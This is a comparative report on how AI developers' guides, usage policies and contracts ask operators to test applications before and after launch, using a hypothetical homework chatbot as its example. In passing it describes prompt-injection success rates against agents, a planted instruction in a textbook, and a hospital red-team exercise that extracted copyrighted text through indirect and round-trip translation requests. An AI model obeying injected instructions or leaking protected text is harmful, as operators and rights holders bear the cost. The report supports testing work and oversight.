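Llama is Meta's family of downloadable models, which predates its current Muse models. The *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), which accompanied Llama 3.1, tells operators that they are responsible for assessing the risks of their own use. It describes Llama as one part of a system that "puts the developer in the driver seat", where "developer" means the operator.

Much of the guide assumes that the operator will fine-tune the model. After training, the operator should test the model on its task and on safety benchmarks, collect more data where it does badly, and repeat until satisfied. Meta lists automatic scoring, human scoring and red teaming as ways to test the model.

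Further on, Meta advises operators to test the whole application after any change to the prompt, in case the change causes a new problem. For example, adding a line that tells the homework company's chatbot to be more encouraging might make it praise wrong answers. This advice would be the most useful to the company, which might only write a system prompt.

Meta also explains why operators should test with harmless questions. Any filter lets some bad content through and blocks some good content, and tightening it to reduce one error usually increases the other. Meta's example is a ban on helping with scams. A model that applies the ban strictly may refuse to explain how a Ponzi scheme works, which doesn't help someone trying to understand fraud. A test set made only of attacks would give the strictest chatbot the best score, even though it might refuse many legitimate questions about economics.

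Meta's red-teaming advice is less detailed than Microsoft's. Meta recommends testers from a range of backgrounds, experts to judge the replies, and regular tests with some form of automated marking to see whether safeguards still work. It doesn't set out rounds of testing or say what testers should record. It adds one test, which is to check whether a model fine-tuned on personal data has memorised any of it.

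The guide sets stricter requirements for languages. Llama 3.1 supports eight languages but can produce text in others it learned from its training data. Meta warns that these may seem supported even though nobody has properly evaluated the model's safety in them. The guide says operators "must ensure" that the model fully supports any language they use, and should test extensively for cultural references and values.

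This fault is easy to miss because fluent text looks like evidence that the model works. A pupil could write to the chatbot in Polish, which isn't one of the eight languages, and get a grammatical reply that the English-speaking team can't judge. The company could find a Polish-speaking teacher to test the chatbot. It would be cheaper to filter out messages in unsupported languages, which Meta also suggests.

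Meta later updated its advice for Llama 4 and renamed it the *Developer Use Guide*. The guide adds advice on agents and on models that reason before they answer, and Meta "recommends following" it. Llama 4 supports 12 languages for text, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, and operators may fine-tune it for others if they comply with the licence.

In its *Developer use guide resources*, Meta acknowledges that operators could build their own tests, but says that it wants the industry to standardise safety evaluations. Until standards mature, it recommends public benchmarks such as HELM, a Stanford project that compares language models. These can help an operator choose a model, but Google gives better advice for testing an application, which is that off-the-shelf datasets probably won't be enough.

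The same page does provide a useful checklist of 13 kinds of harm, taken from the industry group MLCommons. It includes self-harm, hate and "specialized advice", but not doing a child's homework for them, so the company would have to add that.

### The documentation for Meta's 2026 models

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that anyone can download and run on a good home computer. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta tells operators to perform their own "safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications and proposed languages". Meta says this should cover languages because it trained the model on more than 100 of them and hasn't evaluated it in all of them.

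That sentence contains no method, number, pass mark or instruction to test before launch. Elsewhere on the card, Meta recommends building "dedicated evaluation datasets for your use case", which is better advice than its earlier preference for public benchmarks. Meta also admits that its own testing "has not, and could not, cover all scenarios".

Meta does not intend people under 18 to download or use Muse Glimmer. An operator that builds it into a system that minors may use, such as the homework company's chatbot, is responsible for ensuring that the risks have been "fully assessed and appropriately mitigated". Meta doesn't define "fully", but a company would probably have to try out the chatbot to assess those risks.

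Meta offers Muse Spark, the larger model from which it derived Muse Glimmer, through its own API. It lists the Developer Use Guide under "Safety" on the API's website, so operators of the hosted model can at least find the older advice.

Vercel, which resells access to models, offers a version of Muse Spark at a much lower price to customers who let Meta train on their inputs and outputs, according to its page *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*. An operator that tested on this version would give Meta its collection of test attacks. If it also launched on this version, it would give Meta its users' conversations, which would be a serious problem for a product used by children.

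### How specific the documents are

| Question | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI note | Microsoft's red-teaming guide and overview | Meta's 2024 guide | Meta's Muse Glimmer card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to test? | Filters, long inputs, fine-tuned models and other named risks | The model and the application, with and without safeguards | The fine-tuned model, the whole application after prompt changes, languages | The operator's application and languages |
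| How much? | "A variety of inputs" | "Many diverse examples" for each harm | No number | No instruction |
| What counts as passing? | The operator decides | No more harm in a small set, then the operator's own metrics | The operator is satisfied | No mark; risks to under-18s "fully assessed" |
| When to test again? | Continually | After adding safeguards, then periodically | Regularly, and after any prompt change | No instruction |
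| What record to keep? | A fine-tuned model's purpose, scope and limits | Date, input, output and identifier for each finding; measured results | No instruction | No instruction |
| To whom to show it? | Users, for evaluation criteria | Stakeholders, through internal compliance processes | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Of the five companies, Microsoft gives the most detailed guidance on how to organise red teaming and what to record. Like the others, it gives few numbers, so a company could follow the whole procedure with three testers in an afternoon or with thirty over a month.

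Microsoft's guidance mostly names readers for the test results who are inside the operator's own organisation. In a company of six, one person may be the tester, the "key stakeholder" and the compliance department. Foundry lets an operator share its results with outside auditors, but Microsoft presents this as a feature and doesn't tell operators to use it.

### What changes when the operator downloads the model

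An operator that rents a model through Azure OpenAI also gets Microsoft's filters and abuse detection. Meta's Muse Glimmer download contains the model, a component for reading images and another for speeding up replies, but no content filter. Meta "strongly" recommends adding safeguards, which the operator has to choose, install and test.

For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Muse Glimmer together with safeguards that filtered prompts and replies, so its safety results for these uses don't measure how safe the model is without them. An operator that runs the model alone could add Llama Guard, a free filter from Meta, but it would still need to test the combination on its own users' questions.

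The card also reports a test in which 28.4% of attacks on agents succeeded against Muse Glimmer. The attacks' success rates against the two similar models that Meta used for comparison were 25.6% and 40.3%. The homework company therefore shouldn't rely on Muse Glimmer to ignore an instruction hidden in a textbook chapter.

An operator that runs the model itself has to make technical choices that a hosting company would otherwise make. Meta offers compressed versions that fit on smaller machines, and it measured an average accuracy loss of 1.0% across 15 benchmarks for the smallest. That result is weak evidence of whether the compressed model refuses dangerous requests as well as the original does. The operator should test the version it will use.

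Server settings can also spoil a test without anyone noticing. Muse Glimmer often reasons at length before it answers, and the server divides its token limit among the conversations it handles at once, so four conversations sharing 131,072 tokens get 32,768 each. If the model uses up its share while reasoning, it returns no answer and no error message. Meta warns that a quality test would count this as a wrong answer.

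In a safety test, blank replies could instead make the application look safer than it is, because a blank reply contains nothing harmful. Suppose the homework company runs 200 attacks and gets 60 blank replies and 7 harmful ones. A program that counts the blanks as passes would report a failure rate of 3.5%, but the rate is 5% among the 140 attacks that produced an answer. Once the company fixes the setting, some of the 60 attacks that got blank replies may also produce harmful ones.

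Hugging Face (2026) recommends Muse Glimmer for applications where privacy matters, and a homework company that downloaded the model could keep its pupils' messages on its own machines. The company's copy would also stay the same until the company replaced it, so a model update couldn't invalidate earlier test results.

An operator that downloads a model doesn't receive repairs automatically. Some earlier downloads of Muse Glimmer included a faulty template, the file that arranges text before it reaches the model. The fault could leave two conflicting instructions about how much to reason. Meta fixed the template and asked people to download the files again. An operator that missed the request could still be running the faulty version, and would have to repeat its tests after replacing it.

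Operators can also rent a downloadable model from a cloud company, which may supply filters and set its own terms. Operators need to check what that company provides, because the model card won't describe it.

Meta says that it cannot see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded Llama model unless someone sends or publishes it, so it cannot watch for problems after launch when an operator runs its own copy. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama gives addresses for reporting risky outputs and violations, but someone has to notice the problem first. With the homework chatbot, that would probably be a pupil, a parent or a teacher.

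## Testing clauses in usage policies, terms and licences

Of the five companies, only Microsoft appears to place a binding general duty to test on operators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly use their contracts to ban harmful uses, require human review of sensitive decisions and make the operator responsible for its application. Deployers may also have statutory duties beyond these contracts.

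### Microsoft's duty to test

Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* applies to all customers of its AI services. It lists eight things that customers "must ensure" about every application they build. The fourth is that the application is "tested thoroughly, continuously" and has appropriate human oversight, so that customers can find and reduce undesirable behaviour.

Microsoft's earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, in a copy from November 2024, also required customers to test their applications thoroughly, but only "as appropriate for the application and circumstances". That phrase qualified the whole list of requirements. A company selling a haiku generator, for example, could have argued that a few hours of manual testing was enough.

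In February 2025, Microsoft merged its codes for generative AI, face recognition and synthetic speech into the current code. In doing so, it removed "as appropriate" from the testing requirement and added "continuously". Microsoft kept "as appropriate" in another item on the same list, about extra safeguards for particular scenarios, so a lawyer could argue that it removed the phrase from the testing requirement on purpose.

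The practical change is probably smaller, because both codes call for customers to comply "in good faith" and what counts as thorough still depends on the product. The word "continuously" matters more, because an operator that tests only once, before launch, now has a hard time claiming to comply.

Microsoft revised the code on 1 April 2025 to add rules for autonomous systems, and a copy from July 2025 shows no later revision. Customers have to follow whichever version is current.

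Of the six questions, the clause covers when to test again and partly covers what to test. It doesn't specify how much to test or what counts as a pass, and it doesn't require the operator to keep test results or show them to anyone. Microsoft also requires clear documentation of an autonomous system's capabilities and limits. If the homework chatbot started emailing parents on its own, the company would probably have to write such a document, and it would need to look for the chatbot's limits to describe them honestly.

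Another reason to test is that the code's content rules prohibit using Microsoft's services in scenarios where the system is "likely to generate undesired content due to limitations in the models". An operator can't know what its application is likely to generate without testing it.

### Why "thoroughly" is hard to prove breached

Suppose the homework company runs 200 test conversations, finds no failures and launches on Azure. A month later, the chatbot recommends a crash diet to a 13-year-old. The breach would be obvious if the company had done no testing, but it is much harder to establish when 200 test conversations showed no failures.

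A fault that appears once in every 500 conversations has about a 67% chance of not appearing in a test of 200, so the bad reply doesn't prove that the testing was poor. Microsoft could argue that 200 conversations were too few, but its own guides don't give a number.

The clause's stated purpose helps Microsoft a little, because testing has to let the customer find undesirable behaviour and 200 easy sums would not do that. But Microsoft would need to know which questions the company asked. Only the company would have that evidence, and the code doesn't require it to keep any. A company that made an honest attempt could also point to the words "in good faith".

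All of this matters if Microsoft sues for damages or the customer challenges a suspension. Microsoft can cut off a customer much more easily, because customers "deemed by Microsoft" to have violated the code may lose access "at Microsoft's sole discretion". Microsoft can therefore easily invoke the testing clause even though it is difficult to litigate, but the clause's effect depends on Microsoft's willingness to use that power.

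### Anthropic's rules on review and hardware

Anthropic's current Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It imposes no general duty to test an application before launch. Its most detailed requirements cover advice and decisions in 11 "High-risk Areas", which include medicine, credit, housing, employment and education, and hardware that can hurt people.

Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a model's high-risk recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the output, the training or experience to judge it in that field, and any licence the law requires. The operator must also tell the person affected that AI was involved, but doesn't have to name Claude.

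Ordinary tutoring falls outside these rules, but they would apply if the homework company added a feature that tells schools which pupils cheated, because "making a determination of academic misconduct" is on the list. A qualified person, presumably a teacher, would have to review each finding, and the pupil would have to know that AI produced it.

The company could meet both requirements without ever measuring how often the feature accuses an innocent pupil. If 950 of 1,000 essays are honest and the feature wrongly flags 2% of those, it accuses 19 innocent pupils. The teacher may clear some of them, but she sees the cases one at a time and may not notice, for example, that most of the 19 are writing in their second language. By testing the feature on essays whose authorship it already knows, the company would find such a pattern before any pupil was accused.

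Where the law allows it, Anthropic lets an operator act without human review on recommendations that are wholly favourable to the individual in a few situations, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. Approving part of a claim doesn't count as wholly favourable. The exception is sensible, since a person who gets everything they asked for doesn't need the protection of a review. But an insurer that uses it has to be sure that its software recognises partial approvals and sends them to a person. No reviewer would catch one that the software missed, so this is worth testing even though Anthropic doesn't ask for it.

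The hardware rules apply when equipment acts on the model's output without human approval and could injure someone. Anthropic lists six kinds of action, including driving a vehicle where people may be present, controlling hazardous heat and giving someone a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. It must stay within limits that don't depend on the model, such as limits on speed, force or temperature.

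If the homework company sold a chemistry kit in which Claude controlled a hotplate, the hotplate's own controller would have to enforce the maximum temperature, so that a mistaken or manipulated reply couldn't make the hotplate hotter than that. An independent limit protects against this kind of hazard better than testing the model does, because it also works against faults that the tests missed.

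Anthropic's requirement is about how the equipment behaves, and doesn't explicitly tell anyone to test it. The company would still want to check the limit, because otherwise it doesn't know whether it complies. It could have the software request a temperature above the maximum, then unplug the router to see whether the hotplate shuts down.

The policy comes closest to requesting a check before use in the same passage on hardware. Anthropic writes that users "should assess and understand" what could happen if something goes wrong, how badly it could affect people, and how much control they keep over the model, including the risk of prompt injection. This recommendation covers only hardware, and a company could complete the assessment without running any tests.

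### How the high-risk rules changed

Anthropic's June 2024 policy listed seven high-risk categories based on the operator's field, such as law, insurance or journalism. A professional had to review advice and decisions that directly affected individuals. Anthropic strongly encouraged review of other content in those fields but didn't require it.

When Anthropic revised the policy in 2025, it wrote that the high-risk requirements applied to outputs that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses. This left some doubt about whether the requirements covered products such as hiring software, which one business sells to another and whose outputs the job applicant may never see.

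The 2026 version removes most of that doubt. It applies to "anyone" who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, and it lists screening, ranking and rejecting job candidates. Business operations are exempt only if they don't advise or decide about a specific individual. Rijo (2026) compares the two texts in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, written for the marketing news site PPC Land, and counts seven broad categories in the 2025 version and 11 areas plus six physical actions in the new one. Journalism is no longer on the list, so a publisher that generates and posts articles automatically no longer needs a human reviewer under these rules.

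On paper, responsibility for errors has also moved. In 2024, Anthropic told the operator that "your business is responsible" for the accuracy of the information. Under the 2026 policy, the qualified person "remains responsible" for it, and that person may be a teacher who has never seen the contract. The operator is still responsible to Anthropic for its account under the Commercial Terms, so it would be unwise to assume that the new wording releases it from responsibility.

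Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but the new enforcement wording does more than clarify. Rijo points out that the 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to act if it learned of a violation, while the current one allows it to act if it suspects one. Anthropic also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on use, to the existing options of slowing, suspending or ending a customer's access.

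### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's usage policies require human review before an operator automates high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, which is similar to Anthropic's approach. The best argument for a duty to test comes from OpenAI's guidance on under-18s, which says operators "must take reasonable steps" to keep content safe and age-appropriate. A homework company that had never tested its chatbot by posing as a pupil would struggle to call its steps reasonable, though it could argue that filters and parental controls were enough.

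Google's Gemini API terms make the operator responsible for determining which safety settings are necessary and appropriate. This arguably implies some testing, since it is hard to see how an operator could do so without trying the application at different settings. The December 2024 version of Google's Prohibited Use Policy lists banned uses, including automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm individual rights in high-risk fields. That ban concerns human review rather than testing.

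Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, from July 2024, makes operators "solely responsible" for determining whether it is appropriate to use the model. The acceptable use policy, which is part of the licence, also requires them to disclose "any known dangers" of their AI system to end users.

A duty to disclose only "known" dangers gives companies a reason not to test. A company that tests its chatbot in Polish and finds that it gives frightening medical advice has to disclose this, but it could have avoided that duty by not testing, even though its pupils would have faced the same danger. The duty to disclose works properly only if companies also have a duty to look for dangers.

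| Company | Closest clause to a duty to test | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Applications must be "tested thoroughly, continuously" | Loss of access, at Microsoft's sole discretion |
| Anthropic | The customer evaluates whether outputs suit its use; users "should" assess hardware risks | A warning, limits, suspension or termination, on suspicion |
| OpenAI | "Reasonable steps" to keep content safe for minors | Loss of access |
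| Google | The operator works out which safety settings are appropriate | Suspension of access |
| Meta (Llama 3.1) | The operator determines whether its use is appropriate | Loss of the licence and a duty to delete the model |

The sanctions are similar because a developer's main power over an operator is to withdraw the model. A developer can withdraw a hosted model immediately by closing the operator's account. To withdraw Llama, Meta would have to find the operator, tell it to delete its copy and possibly go to court if it refused.

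### How a ban on bad results gives a reason to test

Most of these contracts tell operators to avoid a result, such as harmful content, rather than to carry out a process, such as testing. Microsoft, for example, prohibits content that encourages self-injury, and its content rules apply to an application's output whatever filter settings the customer has chosen. If a company's homework chatbot produces such content, the company has breached the rules even if it tested the chatbot. But testing makes a breach less likely, so the company has a reason to test even where no clause requires it.

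How strong a reason a usage policy gives operators to test depends on its wording. Anthropic bans using its products to promote eating disorders. If a company's chatbot mistakenly recommends a crash diet, that may not count as anyone "using" Claude to promote them, so the company has a better defence than it would under Microsoft's rules about output. Anthropic's wording is stricter for agents. It makes users responsible for "ensuring" that the agents they build comply with the policy, including when those agents act through tools and browsers.

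Anthropic's policy also covers end users, including the pupils. It prohibits submitting AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution, so a 14-year-old who gets the chatbot to write her essay and hands it in as her own has probably broken the policy.

*Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a note on the new policy by the law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may be exposed to risk from what its users do. It suggests that operators check whether their terms of use cover this. The homework company should do that, but few 14-year-olds read terms of use. It would achieve more by finding out how pupils get the chatbot to write their essays and making that harder.

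The threat of losing access can make a test worth paying for. Say, using invented figures, that a company has a 10% chance over a year of a violation serious enough to end its account, and that losing the account would cost it $80,000. If a $3,000 test cut that chance to 4%, the expected saving would be 6% of $80,000, or $4,800, which is more than the test costs.

But this assumes that the developer notices every serious violation. If it catches only one in ten, the expected saving falls to $480, and the contractual threat alone no longer justifies the test. The company would still have other reasons to run it, including the interests of its pupils and of the schools that pay for the chatbot. The threat is weaker still with a downloaded model, because the developer usually can't see the outputs.

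Rules about results have one clear advantage over a duty to test because an operator can't satisfy them with a sham test. But the developer can enforce them only after the application has done something wrong. They also cover only the harms they list, and none of these policies specifically bans, for example, teaching a child the wrong way to do long division.

### Disclaimers and who pays

A *warranty* is a contractual promise about quality, and developers give few of them. The Llama 3.1 licence supplies the model and its output "as is", meaning that the operator accepts them with any faults. In its November 2023 business terms, OpenAI doesn't promise that the service will be free of errors. Anthropic warns in its Usage Policy that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases". An operator that discovers after launch that the model was unsuitable will usually have to bear the cost.

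The contracts also limit what an operator can recover when the developer is at fault. OpenAI's 2023 terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Google's general API terms have capped it at six months' payments. A company that pays $800 a month could recover at most $9,600 from OpenAI or $4,800 from Google. Meta's Llama licence excludes liability for lost profits and indirect losses. Microsoft's code of conduct doesn't cover damages, which fall under the customer's purchase agreement.

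Some terms also require the operator to give the developer an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, the customer indemnifies OpenAI against other people's claims about the customer's application. The Llama licence has a similar clause for claims about the operator's use of the model. If a pupil's parents sued both the homework company and the developer, the company might have to pay the developer's lawyers as well as its own.

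Courts don't always enforce these clauses in full. In English law, a business can't use a contract to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. An indemnity from a small company is also limited to what the company can pay. But the contracts leave most of the financial risk of an untested application with the operator, so an operator that has read them has a good reason to test.

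### Why a harmed user usually can't enforce the contract

If the company breaks its promise to Microsoft to test the chatbot thoroughly, and the 13-year-old follows the crash diet and ends up in hospital, her parents can't normally sue for breach of that promise. Under a rule called *privity of contract*, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and the parties here are the company and Microsoft.

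An outsider can sometimes enforce a contract. American courts generally allow this if the parties intended the contract to benefit her, but not if the benefit is only incidental. English law lets her enforce a term that expressly allows it. She can also enforce a term that appears to benefit her, unless the contract shows that the parties didn't intend her to be able to enforce it.

Anthropic writes that its high-risk rules "are meant to protect individuals". If a landlord rejected a tenant's rental application on Claude's recommendation, without any human review, she could quote that sentence in a legal claim, but she would probably still lose. Commercial contracts often state that outsiders have no rights under them, and the policy's only sanctions are those Anthropic applies to its customers. Microsoft's testing clause gives outsiders even less support, since its stated purpose is to help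 customers find faults.

Even if a court let the 13-year-old's parents enforce the clause, they would also have to show that thorough testing would have prevented the injury. The company could reply that 200 test conversations would probably not have revealed a fault this rare.

They would have a better chance with a claim against the homework company for negligence or under consumer protection law, neither of which depends on the contract with Microsoft. The testing clause could still be useful as evidence, because a company that promised to test and didn't will struggle to argue that careful businesses don't test. However, a court wouldn't have to treat the clause as the legal standard of care.

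Marks & Clerk ask whether contractual terms are a sufficient remedy or whether governments need to regulate and enforce. The pupil's case is a good reason to doubt that contractual terms are enough, because only the supplier is entitled to enforce the promise to test, and it wasn't hurt and earns money from the account.

The school is in a stronger position than the pupil because it has its own contract with the homework company. Before signing, it could ask for a clause requiring 1,000 test conversations before launch, repeat tests whenever the model changes, and a copy of the results. If the company skipped the tests, the school could enforce the clause itself. It would be much easier to prove that the company hadn't run 1,000 conversations than to prove that its testing wasn't "thorough".

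## Testing duties backed by proof or audit

Microsoft would struggle to prove that a customer had breached its code of conduct by not testing thoroughly. Under Microsoft's promise about copyright, however, the customer has to prove that it tested, and it can lose legal protection if it has no record of the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic claim a right to audit companies that serve children, but none of the safeguards they list for those companies is a test.

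### Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. If an operator's application prints two pages of a novel, the copyright owner may sue the operator. Under the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft defends customers against claims like this. When Microsoft extended the commitment to its Azure OpenAI service, it also promised to pay any adverse judgment.

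The promise, in the *For Online Services* part of Microsoft's licensing terms, has five conditions. The customer must not have disabled or evaded the product's safety systems. It must not use the output in a way that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe someone's rights. It must have the rights to its input, and the claim can't be about trademarks. Finally, if the customer can configure the product's system prompt or other safety systems, it must have implemented every safeguard that Microsoft lists on a separate web page.

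That page, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, requires the customer to have evaluated its own application with tests designed to detect third-party content in the output. The customer can use red teaming, systematic measurement or an equivalent method, and doesn't have to test Microsoft's services directly. If the tests reveal "significant ongoing reproduction" of other people's content, the customer must address it. The customer must also keep a report of the results and the fixes, and give it to Microsoft if a claim arises. These requirements took effect on 1 December 2023.

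Two other safeguards took effect on the same day. The system prompt must tell the model not to infringe copyright, and Microsoft offers sample wording. An application for open-ended writing must also run two filters, one that blocks protected text and one that blocks jailbreak attempts. For applications that generate code, the first filter can label a match instead of blocking it, provided the customer complies with the licence cited in the label.

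Since 21 May 2024, Microsoft's promise has had an exception for operators that use the filter *asynchronously*, meaning that the application shows text to the user while the filter is still checking it. The promise doesn't cover any passage that the filter flags after the user has seen it. An operator that chooses this setting for speed therefore gives up protection for the passages most likely to cause trouble.

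Microsoft exempts products whose safety systems are fixed, such as many of its own Copilot assistants. A company that only uses one of these doesn't have to write a system prompt or keep a report. A company using GitHub's coding products only has to block output that duplicates existing code or comply with that code's licences.

The exemption depends on what the customer could change. In August 2026, Microsoft reworded the fifth condition so that one rule covers every eligible product with configurable controls. SAMexpert, a firm that advises on Microsoft licences, says in its *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) for that month that the condition applies even to a customer that keeps the default settings.

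Microsoft can change its requirements page without changing the contract that refers to it. Customers normally get six months to meet a new requirement after Microsoft publishes it, but requirements for a new service, feature, model or use case can apply from launch. An operator that switches to a new model should therefore reread the page first.

The contract also changes. In June 2026, Microsoft deleted a sentence that named Copilot Studio, its tool for building chatbots and agents, as a product that the promise covers. The June edition of SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reports that Microsoft did not mention the deletion in its description of the changes, and that the separate page still covered the product. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists another edit on 15 November, to the terms on responsible use of AI. An operator would be wise to save a dated copy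 of both documents with its test report, since a lawsuit may arrive years after the output that caused it.

### One claim, with and without the report

Suppose an eight-person company builds a writing assistant on Azure OpenAI and sells it to small businesses that publish newsletters. A bakery prints 250 words about sourdough that the assistant produced. The text turns out to come almost word for word from a food writer's memoir, and her publisher sues the company.

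Before launch, the company collected 60 books, articles and song lyrics and wrote five prompts for each. The prompts included requests for the opening lines, for a translation into French and back, and for a piece in the author's style. A program compared the 300 replies with the originals and flagged the 12 that shared more than 30 consecutive words. The company strengthened its system prompt and repeated the test, and the program flagged one reply. After the company changed the system prompt again, the program flagged none. The company wrote up the tests and changes in three pages.

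The company now sends Microsoft the claim, the three pages, its system prompt and its filter settings. If the company also meets the other conditions, Microsoft must defend it.

The memoir didn't need to be among the 60 works. Microsoft requires the company to have tested and dealt with significant copying it found, but it doesn't require the company to have caught this passage. That is fair, because a program like this can only detect copying from works the tester has, and no small company has every book.

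Suppose that the company ran the same tests and made the same fixes, but kept no record. Microsoft requires a customer seeking a defence to demonstrate that it complied. The company can show its system prompt and filter settings, but it can't show that it ran the tests, so Microsoft has grounds to refuse. Running the tests again after the lawsuit probably wouldn't help, because the safeguards must have been in place in the application that produced the passage.

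The company would then have to hire its own lawyers. It could still win, since losing Microsoft's protection doesn't mean that it infringed anyone's copyright. But the promise also releases customers from any duty in their licensing agreement to defend Microsoft against claims over the same output. Without the promise, the company might have to pay for both defences if the publisher also sued Microsoft.

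A report can also count against the company. If the company had found the 12 copied passages and launched without fixing anything, its report would suggest that it had failed to address the problem. The report would also be evidence that the company should have known its output was likely to infringe, which would break another of the five conditions. In an American court, the publisher's lawyers could probably demand to see the report.

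### How specific the requirement is

| Question | What Microsoft requires | What the operator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What to test? | The operator's application, for third-party content in its output | Which works to look for, and how to prompt for them |
| How much? | Nothing | The number of works and prompts |
| What counts as passing? | No "significant ongoing reproduction" left unaddressed | How long a passage, or how many, is significant |
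| When to test again? | Nothing explicit | Whether a new model or system prompt calls for a new report |
| What record to keep? | A report of results and mitigations | How much detail to include, and how long to keep it |
| To whom to show it? | Microsoft, if a claim arises | Whether to show anyone else |

Microsoft clearly answers three of the six questions, including the two about records, which most safety guides neglect. A lawyer could argue that "ongoing" implies repeat testing, because a single round of tests can't show whether copying continues. An operator would be taking a risk by relying on a two-year-old report about a model it no longer uses.

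Microsoft requires proof of testing only for copying, the subject on which it has promised to pay. If the homework chatbot ran on Azure OpenAI, the company could produce a thorough report on whether it reproduces children's novels without checking whether it recommends crash diets. Microsoft warns on the same page that its list is not exhaustive and that customers must also follow the code of conduct.

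### A hospital that ran the test

The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston tested its internal chatbot, GPT4DFCI, partly to qualify for Microsoft's promise. *Red Teaming for Generative AI* (Wen, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. On 18 November 2024, 42 people from the institute, universities, government and companies, including Microsoft, spent two hours trying to extract protected material from the chatbot. They documented 156 attempts in four categories.

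Testers had the most success extracting text from books. The chatbot often refused direct requests, but it recited the dedication of the first *Harry Potter* novel when testers asked indirectly, and again when they asked for a translation into Italian and back. Of the attempts on books, 23% produced verbatim text, all of it dedications or single sentences. None of the attempts on newspaper articles or scientific papers succeeded. The chatbot also didn't reproduce clinical notes word for word, although it reformatted them and sometimes invented plausible details where testers had deleted the real ones.

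The word "significant" gives little guidance on how to judge these results. A 23% success rate sounds high, but a dedication is a very short part of a novel, and the testers deliberately picked famous books that the model had probably seen many times. The institute still added "Avoid copyright infringement" to the system prompt, and the live version has included it since January 2025. Wen and colleagues call this a first step and don't report repeating the attacks afterwards, so the instruction's effect is unknown.

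Microsoft had required an instruction of this kind since December 2023. If GPT4DFCI had no instruction about copyright before January 2025, Microsoft's promise probably didn't cover what the chatbot wrote until then, however good the testing was. Even an institution with its own lawyers and an AI governance committee can apparently miss a requirement, or at least meet it late.

Berry (2025), an analyst who studies Microsoft's licensing, predicts in *Trust but Verify Your Data in Microsoft's AI Services* that few customers will meet the conditions for the promise. He also expects complying with Microsoft's AI terms to involve extra services, costs and staff training. This is one analyst's judgement, but the Dana-Farber case makes it believable.

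A small operator can probably afford the testing itself. Forty-two people working for two hours is 84 hours, which costs $5,040 at an invented rate of $60 an hour, not counting preparation. If defending a copyright claim would cost $250,000, the test pays for itself once the chance of a claim exceeds about 2%. If the company has only an even chance of meeting all the other conditions, the threshold rises to about 4%. A newsletter assistant might face that much risk, but a chatbot that explains fractions probably doesn't.

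### Indemnities from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon

OpenAI and Anthropic also promise to protect business customers against intellectual-property claims over a model's output, but neither expressly requires the customer to have tested its application.

Under OpenAI's Service Terms, as updated on 13 November 2026, an API customer loses the protection if it or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides. This exclusion more naturally describes features that act on the output, so a lawyer would have only a weak argument that it also covers an operator's failure to run Promptfoo, the red-teaming program that OpenAI agreed to buy and now recommends. The exclusion for output that operators have modified or combined with other companies' products is a greater risk to them, because most applications do one or the other.

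Anthropic comes slightly closer to making testing a condition of its indemnity. Its Commercial Terms exclude claims from the indemnity to the extent that they arise from the customer's breach of the agreement, and the agreement requires customers to evaluate whether outputs are "appropriate" for their use case. Anthropic could therefore argue that a writing-assistant company that never looked at its outputs had breached that duty and lost the indemnity. It would still have to show that the claim arose from the breach, and "appropriate" doesn't obviously mean "free of copied text". Unlike Microsoft, Anthropic doesn't require a report.

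The indemnity could be worth far more than anything else the customer can claim from Anthropic. Anthropic generally limits its liability to 12 months' fees, but that limit doesn't apply to its duty to defend and indemnify, so Anthropic might have to pay a copyright judgment many times that amount.

Neither developer protects a customer that knew, or should have known, that it was infringing someone's rights. This gives customers a slight reason not to test, because a company that has seen its application copy song lyrics can't plead ignorance. But ignorance is less useful here than under Meta's duty to disclose "known" dangers, because a court could decide that a company selling a lyric-writing tool should have known it might copy lyrics, even if it never tested the tool.

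Google announced its own indemnity in October 2023, according to *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content*, an article on Mondaq, which republishes legal commentary. The announcement doesn't show whether Google requires customers to test, and it is also unclear whether Amazon does. An operator on either company's cloud should check its contract for any required filters, tests or record-keeping.

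### Safeguards for children

The homework company's more serious risks concern its pupils, and for these the developers ask for a different kind of proof. OpenAI requires operators serving minors to take "reasonable steps", which may include disclosures to minors about AI, content filters, monitoring with a way to escalate high-risk conversations, and age checks where appropriate.

Anthropic's guidelines for organisations serving minors contain a similar list with a few additions. An organisation must tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, and it should state on its website that it complies with child-safety and privacy law. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, but it warns that such measures are not infallible and that the organisation still needs its own safeguards.

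| Safeguard | Who lists it | What kind of measure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Age verification or age assurance | OpenAI and Anthropic | Age check |
| Content filtering | OpenAI and Anthropic | Filter |
| Monitoring and reporting | OpenAI and Anthropic | Monitoring after launch |
| Advice to minors on using AI responsibly | OpenAI and Anthropic | Disclosure or education |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI system | Anthropic | Disclosure |
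| Public statement of legal compliance | Anthropic | Disclosure |
| Child-safety system prompt | Anthropic, where it provides one | Instruction to the model |
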